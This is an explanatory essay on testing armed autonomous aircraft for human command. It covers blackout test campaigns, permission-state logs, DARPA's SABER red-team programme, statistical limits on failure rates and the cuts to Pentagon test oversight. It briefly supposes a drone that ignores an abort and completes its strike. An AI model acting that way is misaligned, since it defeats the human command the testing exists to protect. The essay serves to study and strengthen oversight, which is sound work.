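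Software is taking over some of the red team's work, at least on code. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of language-model agents to find logic flaws in open-source drone autopilots. Existing tools tend to miss these flaws, which often depend on how several modules and commands interact and may not cause a crash. The agents analyse the code, run it and study the logs. People still have to inspect physical parts of the aircraft, such as the cables.

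### A blackout campaign

For the example aircraft, the most important campaign would test the rules for lost communications. The aircraft carries a dummy missile, and a recorder replaces the firing circuit. The testers vary five things:

| What varies | Number of settings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the link loss | 6 | before the authorization, just after it, just before it expires |
| Length of the link loss | 5 | one second, one minute, the rest of the flight |
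| Navigation quality | 4 | good, drifting, lost, coming and going |
| Decoys near the target | 3 | none, one, several |
| Moment of an abort or a change of target | 10 | before, during or after the loss |

This gives 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 3,600 combinations. A computer can simulate them in 60 hours at one minute each, but flying them at ten a day would take about a year. A smaller set could include every pair of settings at least once. It needs at least 60 runs, since the two longest lists alone have 6 × 10 pairs, but it may miss a fault that requires three conditions together. A reasonable plan is to simulate all the combinations, use a falsifier to search between the listed settings, and fly the runs with the lowest margins along with a few ordinary ones.

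Tests should cover many timings because faults can appear only in short windows. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, simulated a pilot taking over a small drone during take-off by switching to a manual mode. They ran 20 simulations for each range of switch times. When the pilot switched within the first second, every run had a failure. Between one and five seconds, 65% did, and between five and ten seconds none did, so testing only the last range would have missed the problem. All the failures between one and five seconds occurred while the autopilot was still in one mode that precedes the mission software's control.

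A campaign also needs a rule for judging each run. Chambers and colleagues use a decision tree to classify runs as pass, fail or invalid. A run is invalid if the intended conditions never occurred, for example because the authorization had expired before the link dropped. Counting such runs as passes would make the aircraft look safer than it is.

During each run, the testers record the permission state at every tick. Burak Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute proposes this as a standard measurement. It recommends checking whether authority contracts at the declared point, whether it returns too early, whether pulsed interference can make it switch back and forth, and whether old evidence can survive a change of software version. It also recommends that designers state beforehand what must be true for each kind of action, from navigating and tracking to recommending and carrying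 out an attack. Testers need that list to know when authority should have contracted.

Suppose the designers have decided that the aircraft loses permission to attack within half a second of bad navigation. To regain it, the aircraft needs 30 seconds of good navigation and a fresh authorization. One simulated run might look like this:

| Seconds | Event | Attack permitted, as designed | Attack permitted, as recorded |
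|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The 60-second authorization begins | yes | yes |
| 20 | The link fails | yes | yes |
| 35 | Navigation fails | no | no, after 0.1 s |
| 41 | Navigation recovers | no | yes |
| 60 | The authorization expires | no | no |
| 75 | The link returns | no | no |

The contraction passes with a margin of 0.4 seconds, but the recovery fails. The requirement is "attack permitted only if c ≥ 30", where c is again the number of seconds of uninterrupted good navigation. Its robustness is the smallest value of c − 30 while attacks are permitted. At 41 seconds, attacks are permitted and c is 0, so the robustness is −30.

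The aircraft never released the missile in this run. A test that checked only for releases would have recorded a success, although for 19 seconds the aircraft could have attacked based on evidence it should have discarded. The best argument for recording the permission state is that it reveals faults even in runs where no target is in view.

Testers should also include some runs with good conditions throughout, because an aircraft that never permits an attack would pass all the other tests. Other runs should combine decoys with a change of track, to check whether the authorization stays with the vehicle the operator picked. Testers should also log what the operator's console displayed. Chambers and colleagues describe a 2020 crash in which poor satellite and compass signals put a drone into a degraded mode, and its operator did not notice at first.

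### From simulation to the field

A simulation can produce violations that would not occur on the real aircraft, and it can miss violations that would. Testers can discover the first kind of error by repeating the run on the real aircraft. The second kind is worse, because they do not know which run to repeat.

In flight, the X-62A exceeded g-force limits that it never exceeded in the model its guard used. The excess was only fractions of a g, but it changed the robustness from positive to negative. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and geofence, so the same simulation can be good enough for one formula but not for another.

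Simplifying a simulator speeds up the search but may widen the gap between the simulator and the real system. Sayom and Garcia reduced their drone to two modes and two variables, battery level and altitude. Each run took 24.7 seconds in the full simulation and less than half a second in the reduced one, so 200 runs would take under two minutes instead of 82. They showed that both versions withheld the parachute under the same conditions. This confirms that the simplification didn't cause the fault, but one shared failure can't establish that the two versions agree everywhere, or that either matches a real drone. Chambers and colleagues, by contrast, checked the outcomes of their simulations on physical drones in the field.

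Testers can measure the gap by flying some of the simulated runs and comparing the margins. Suppose that in 20 such pairs, aborts take effect up to 0.3 seconds later on the aircraft than in the simulator. A simulated margin of less than 0.3 seconds should then no longer count as a pass, and engineers would need to re-examine Run A in the first table, which passed by 0.1 seconds. Statistical analysis is needed to determine how much confidence 20 pairs justify, but even a few comparisons are better than assuming that the simulator is exact. The pairs should include runs with comfortable simulated margins, because testers could miss failures if the simulator is wrong about those runs.

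The Department of Defense guidebook similarly warns that surrogate platforms, on which testers try out autonomy software before the final vehicle is ready, may not be accurate or realistic enough to give meaningful results everywhere.

### What the Pentagon does now

The September 2025 guidebook's short chapter on adversarial testing recommends using simulated enemy forces and adversary AI to look for weaknesses, repeating the tests as knowledge of the system grows, and checking each layer of defence. It notes as a limitation that assumptions about the adversary "may not fully represent real-world threats", which reduces the value of the tests. It also mentions the cost and the wear on vehicles that repeatedly go through hostile scenarios.

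Tests that assume a jammer transmits in ten-second bursts may provide little evidence about one that transmits in two-second bursts. An optimizer can vary the burst length, but only if someone thought to include bursts. The chapter sets no minimum number of runs and no stopping rule. The guidebook also recommends red-teaming weapons already in service, because complete testing before deployment is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare.

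Oktenli cites a firmer text, DoD Manual 5000.101, which directs that operational tests of autonomous systems include electronic attack and adversarial inputs, and calls for exploring failed and degraded states. By Oktenli's account, the Pentagon already requires most elements of a blackout campaign but has not made it standard to record the permission state over time.

DARPA's main project in this area is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA's *SABER* page justifies the project by noting that researchers have usually tested attacks on AI under "relatively pristine control", so the risks to systems on a battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that the researchers often had complete control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings, which an enemy would not normally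 have. SABER is meant to build a model red team that combines physical, electronic, cyber and AI-specific methods. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team will get different amounts of information about the systems, to find out how much such access matters.

The programme manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, presented a 24-month plan with two exercises of nine months each. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make a small autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has experiments after one, three, six and nine months, with the red team's effectiveness to be calculated as

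R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, and the weights θ add up to 1. The first experiment sets a baseline, and R should then rise by 10%, 20% and 40%.

A red team can reach these targets without doing any more damage. With equal weights and P = 0.6, T = 0.5 and C = 0.4, R is 2. If T and C fall to a combined 0.65 while P stays at 0.6, R rises to 2.4, the full 20% increase. For the drone, Bastian's slide also lists the mission *failure* rate as the figure under attack. Taken literally, that would make R fall as the attacks got better, so the formula works only if the figure is the success rate under attack.

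Companies have started work. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise.

SABER should produce much better evidence than laboratory demonstrations do about whether an enemy can stop these machines. But its main measurements, average speed and mission success, do not cover human command. A drone that ignored an abort and completed its strike would count as a success for its developers, and the red team would get no credit for making it ignore the abort.

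## What test results can establish

If testers fly 300 blackout runs with the example aircraft and see no violation of any command formula, the true failure rate may still be above zero, but the results limit how high it can plausibly be.

### The limit from a clean record

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

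(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time at ten flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 6 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 3 million | one in a million | about 820 years |

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one such campaign in 20 would finish without a failure. If one run fails, testers need 473 runs in total, instead of about 300, to claim a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence. They cannot repair the fault and delete the failed run from the record. The repaired aircraft is a new version, and its count starts at zero unless engineers can show that the repair leaves the earlier results valid.

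The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the testers fly 30 runs on each of ten days, and a fault in the camera software appears only in a certain kind of haze. All 30 runs on a hazy day would fail, so the testers have only ten trials for this fault. The upper limit on the share of bad days is then 26%.

The formula also applies only if testers sample conditions in the proportions expected in service, so it doesn't apply to a test campaign that concentrates on moments when losing the link would be most dangerous.

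### Failure rates too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing cannot demonstrate the failure rates people want from aircraft software. A common limit for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion flight hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night.

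They also rejected the obvious ways around this, such as having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, three versions rarely fail together. But experiments had shown that such versions often fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that they fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as before.

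The argument applies less to the authorization gate's software, because a test rig could run 1,000 decisions a second and finish three million in 50 minutes. The result would cover only the software and the kinds of message the rig generated, whereas a flight also involves the switch, the radio and the operator.

Later researchers used Bayesian statistics, which update a prior degree of belief with new evidence, to give credit for proofs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, combine a probability that software has no faults at all with a record of failure-free operation. In a simplified version, let θ be the probability, before any trial, that the gate cannot fail in the way the trials test for. If it can fail, let p be its failure rate. After n clean trials, the probability that the next one fails is

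(1 − θ)·p·(1 − p)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Since p is unknown, a cautious engineer uses the value that gives the highest probability of failure on the next trial. That value is close to 1/n, because a large p would almost certainly have caused a failure already and a tiny p adds little risk. With θ = 0.9 and 300 trials without a failure, the probability is about one in 7,600. An engineer who started by considering every failure rate equally likely would get one in 302 from the same trials.

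Reaching one in a million takes about 39,000 clean trials with θ = 0.9 and about 3,700 with θ = 0.99. The smaller number is roughly a year of flying at ten flights a day, which is far more realistic than three million trials. But the result depends heavily on θ, and no experiment has measured how often the assumptions behind a weapon's proof turn out to be false. If an electrician has just found an undocumented wire to the firing circuit, 0.99 is too high.

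Littlewood and Rushby (2012) derived a related rule for two-part systems in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. Suppose a neural network tries to cross the fence on one flight in 100, and there is a one in 100 probability that the verified guard around it has any fault. The probability that the aircraft crosses the fence on a given flight is then at most one in 10,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the guard has a fault doesn't depend on how difficult a flight is. The rule doesn't help if the guard takes its position from the network's camera, because that guard has a fault from the start.

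### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Test statistics put a limit on the error rate averaged over conditions, but an enemy can make a rare error happen every time, as with the tarpaulins on the road. Suppose the tracker swaps two vehicles in one traffic situation out of a million, when a lorry overtakes at a certain distance while a certain shadow crosses the road. The chance of seeing this error in 300 random trials is 0.03%. After three million clean trials, the testers could claim an error rate of at most one in a million, but an enemy who found that situation could still stage it on every patrol.

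The simulated F-16 problem in the previous section is a real example. Random sampling found no violation in 15,000 simulations, which puts the 95% upper limit on the violation rate at 0.02%, but FReaK found a violation with a single simulation. Both results are correct. A commander should use the random samples to judge the risk from bad luck and the search to judge the risk from an intelligent enemy.

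A search that finds no violation supports a claim if the testers state how strong the search was. For the example aircraft, a useful statement would be: "In 10,000 simulations over these five variables and ranges, a falsifier with full access to the simulator found no release without a current authorization, and the smallest margin was 0.4 seconds." The HACMS result had the same form because it included the testers' time and access, which were six weeks, all the source code and administrator rights in one partition.

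Testers can measure how well a search finds faults by planting some. If engineers secretly insert 20 faults into copies of the software and the search finds all of them, the formula for clean records gives a 95% upper limit of 14% on the share it misses. That limit applies only to faults like the planted ones, and engineers tend to plant faults they have seen before. Testers also need to date the result, since an enemy with next year's AI tools may search better.

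Because a theorem also covers the worst case, it makes sense to focus proofs on what an enemy can influence most directly, such as the handling of delayed and repeated messages.

### Rules for testing learning systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* sets out how the American armed forces must test AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, as the example aircraft's network does. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. In July 2026 *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the department, which now also uses the name Department of War, still showed the manual's original date of December 2024 and no changes. An armed aircraft that used a language model to plan its patrol would therefore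 fall outside the manual, although Directive 3000.09 would still impose a general duty to test it.

One of the manual's most useful rules is that testers must keep an independent dataset that developers never see. It must include familiar examples, new kinds of examples and erroneous inputs. If developers could train the network on the test pictures, an error-free result would show only that the network had memorized them.

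Repeated attempts can also make a passing result misleading. Suppose developers submit 20 versions of a network, each of which mislabels 1% of vehicles and is tested on 300 new pictures. A single version has a 5% chance of making no errors, but the chance that at least one of the 20 makes none is about 63%. Testers should therefore report how many versions failed before one passed.

The manual requires tests of evasion and of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a network learns from. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behaviour. Under the manual, testers must define for themselves how much of this testing is adequate. That is reasonable for a document that covers everything from logistics software to missiles, but it means a programme could comply with either 60 runs or 3,000.

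### Retesting and waivers

The Department of Defense directive requires further verification and testing of any change made to a weapon after its first operational test, to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must look for new operating states, and the Pentagon's operational test office can order additional tests of each one. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

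Engineers can apply these rules to the gate almost automatically by having a model checker list and compare the states of the old and new versions. The rules are harder to apply to a retrained neural network, which may change the score of every vehicle on the road while leaving the aircraft's modes and transitions exactly the same. Engineers must still test the new software, but the change may not trigger a larger test.

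Testing may also struggle to keep up with retraining. An armed force that retrains its network every month and flies ten test runs a day would complete 300 runs just as the next version arrived. The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can reprogram a weapon's algorithms rapidly, so it requires both quick updates and thorough retests. Keeping the gate separate from the network helps because the proof about the gate still holds after retraining, and testers can concentrate on recognition and tracking.

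The directive's waiver for urgent cases covers only the senior review and does not mention the section on testing, so a waived weapon must still be tested. But the waiver removes one of the main checks on that testing, because senior officials use the review to confirm that the tests took place under realistic conditions and covered enemy action.

### Who checks the tests

The armed services run most operational tests of their own weapons. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans for major programmes and evaluates the results for the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Its capacity has shrunk sharply since May 2025, when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization.

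According to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the office's budget would fall by two-thirds, from $336 million in fiscal 2026 to $112 million in fiscal 2027, while the total for research, development and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion. The office's share would fall from $1.60 to 33 cents per $1,000 of that total. These are requests, and the Congressional Research Service noted in August 2026 that Congress had not yet passed a defence appropriation for the year.

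The staff cuts have already happened. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists 89 authorized civilian positions at the office in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 within a year.

Oversight is most limited for weapons on the Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding new systems faster. In *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, Scanlon (2026) reports that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026. The directive's testing rules apply to every acquisition route, but for most of these programmes the service that wants the weapon also judges the test.

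DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office removed all its public reports from its website, which will make that claim hard for outsiders to check.

The shortage matters for human command because a changed weapon undergoes the larger retests only if this office orders them, and the Senate's draft defence bill would add to the office's work.

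### From evidence to a fielding decision

Officials deciding whether to field the aircraft can use an assurance case, a structured argument like the one the HACMS team assembled. It starts with a claim narrow enough to defend. For the example aircraft, the claim might be that on daytime patrols of this road, with this version of the software, every launch occurs within about a minute after an operator's grant, and at most one launch in 50 is at a vehicle that is not an approved rocket launcher. The case covers events only up to launch because the missile has its own test record.

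The test results in this table are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What somebody has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| The gate arms the missile only with a current token for the tracked vehicle | Machine-checked proof | The key is secret, and the hardware and clock work as modelled |
| No other path leads to the firing circuit | Wiring inspection and electrical tests | Every later wiring change leads to a new inspection |
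| Operators approve only rocket launchers | 300 approvals in realistic exercises, none of them wrong | Operators are as careful in service as in exercises |
| The tracker stays with the approved vehicle | 300 approaches without a swap | Traffic in service resembles traffic in the trials |
| An enemy cannot easily cause a swap | Six weeks of red teaming and 10,000 directed simulations found no way | The enemy searches no better than the testers did |

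The operator trials and the tracker trials each give an upper limit of 1% on their error rate. Either error can cause a launch at the wrong vehicle, so the limits add up to 2%, which is the one launch in 50. Each limit has a 5% chance of coming from a lucky record, so confidence in the total is only 90%. If testers instead checked for both errors in the same 300 exercises and found neither, the combined limit would be 1% at 95% confidence.

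In this case, further proofs about the gate would hardly change the 2%, because nearly all of it comes from the operator and the tracker. Cancelling the authorization whenever the tracker loses sight of the vehicle would address the tracker's share. The last row has no percentage, and adding one would be misleading, so the person who signs has to judge how capable the enemy is.

That person could reasonably approve the aircraft for this road and refuse it for a town, where traffic is denser and the tracker's record doesn't apply. The approval should lapse when the network changes. It should also lapse if a swap occurs on a patrol in service, since the limit on swaps would then need recalculating.

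Assurance cases can fail badly when their authors already believe the conclusion. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A remedy is to pay a separate team to look for flaws in the case, such as a path to the trigger that the second row of the table does not cover.

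### Does testing cost too much time?

Hegseth argues for the cuts by saying that the test office slows the delivery of weapons to troops. The order calls some of the office's functions "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. *Test subject*, an article on the cuts, reports that military leaders often see the office as too risk-averse, too late to get involved and too slow to report.

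The case for speed is strongest when troops are already under attack. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejecting "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". If a new gun would save two lives a month, delaying it for six months of tests that find no problems would lead to 12 deaths it would have prevented. Waiting also leaves troops with their existing weapons, which may make more mistakes than the new one.

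Defenders of the office reply that independent testing is a legal minimum. Federal law bars major weapon programmes from full production until they complete operational tests. The law of war forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, and without test data a legal reviewer can hardly tell whether a learning system meets that standard. In *Test subject*, Douglas Schmidt, who approved Manual 5000.101 as director of the office, compares letting the services evaluate their own weapons to letting students grade their own papers. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth that quotes a GAO concern that the services may use fast-track routes to avoid operational testing.

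The law supports the defenders on whether to test and who should check, but it does not set a number of runs. For the example aircraft, the practical choice is between about six days of flying, with a limit of 4.9%, and 30 days, with a limit of 1%. Six days might be enough for a gun that shoots at small drones over open sea, as long as no crewed aircraft can come within its range. For use on a road with a bus route, the other 24 days of testing are well worth doing.

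Much of the delay that military leaders complain about comes from testing too late. According to the same letter, GAO found in December 2025 that the policies for the Pentagon's main purchasing routes largely left out practices such as involving testers early. Testers who join while engineers are still designing the gate can ask for a log of the permission state, whereas adding one to a finished aircraft might take months. Involving testers earlier requires more of them at the start of each programme, but the office now has about half as many civilian positions as before the cuts.
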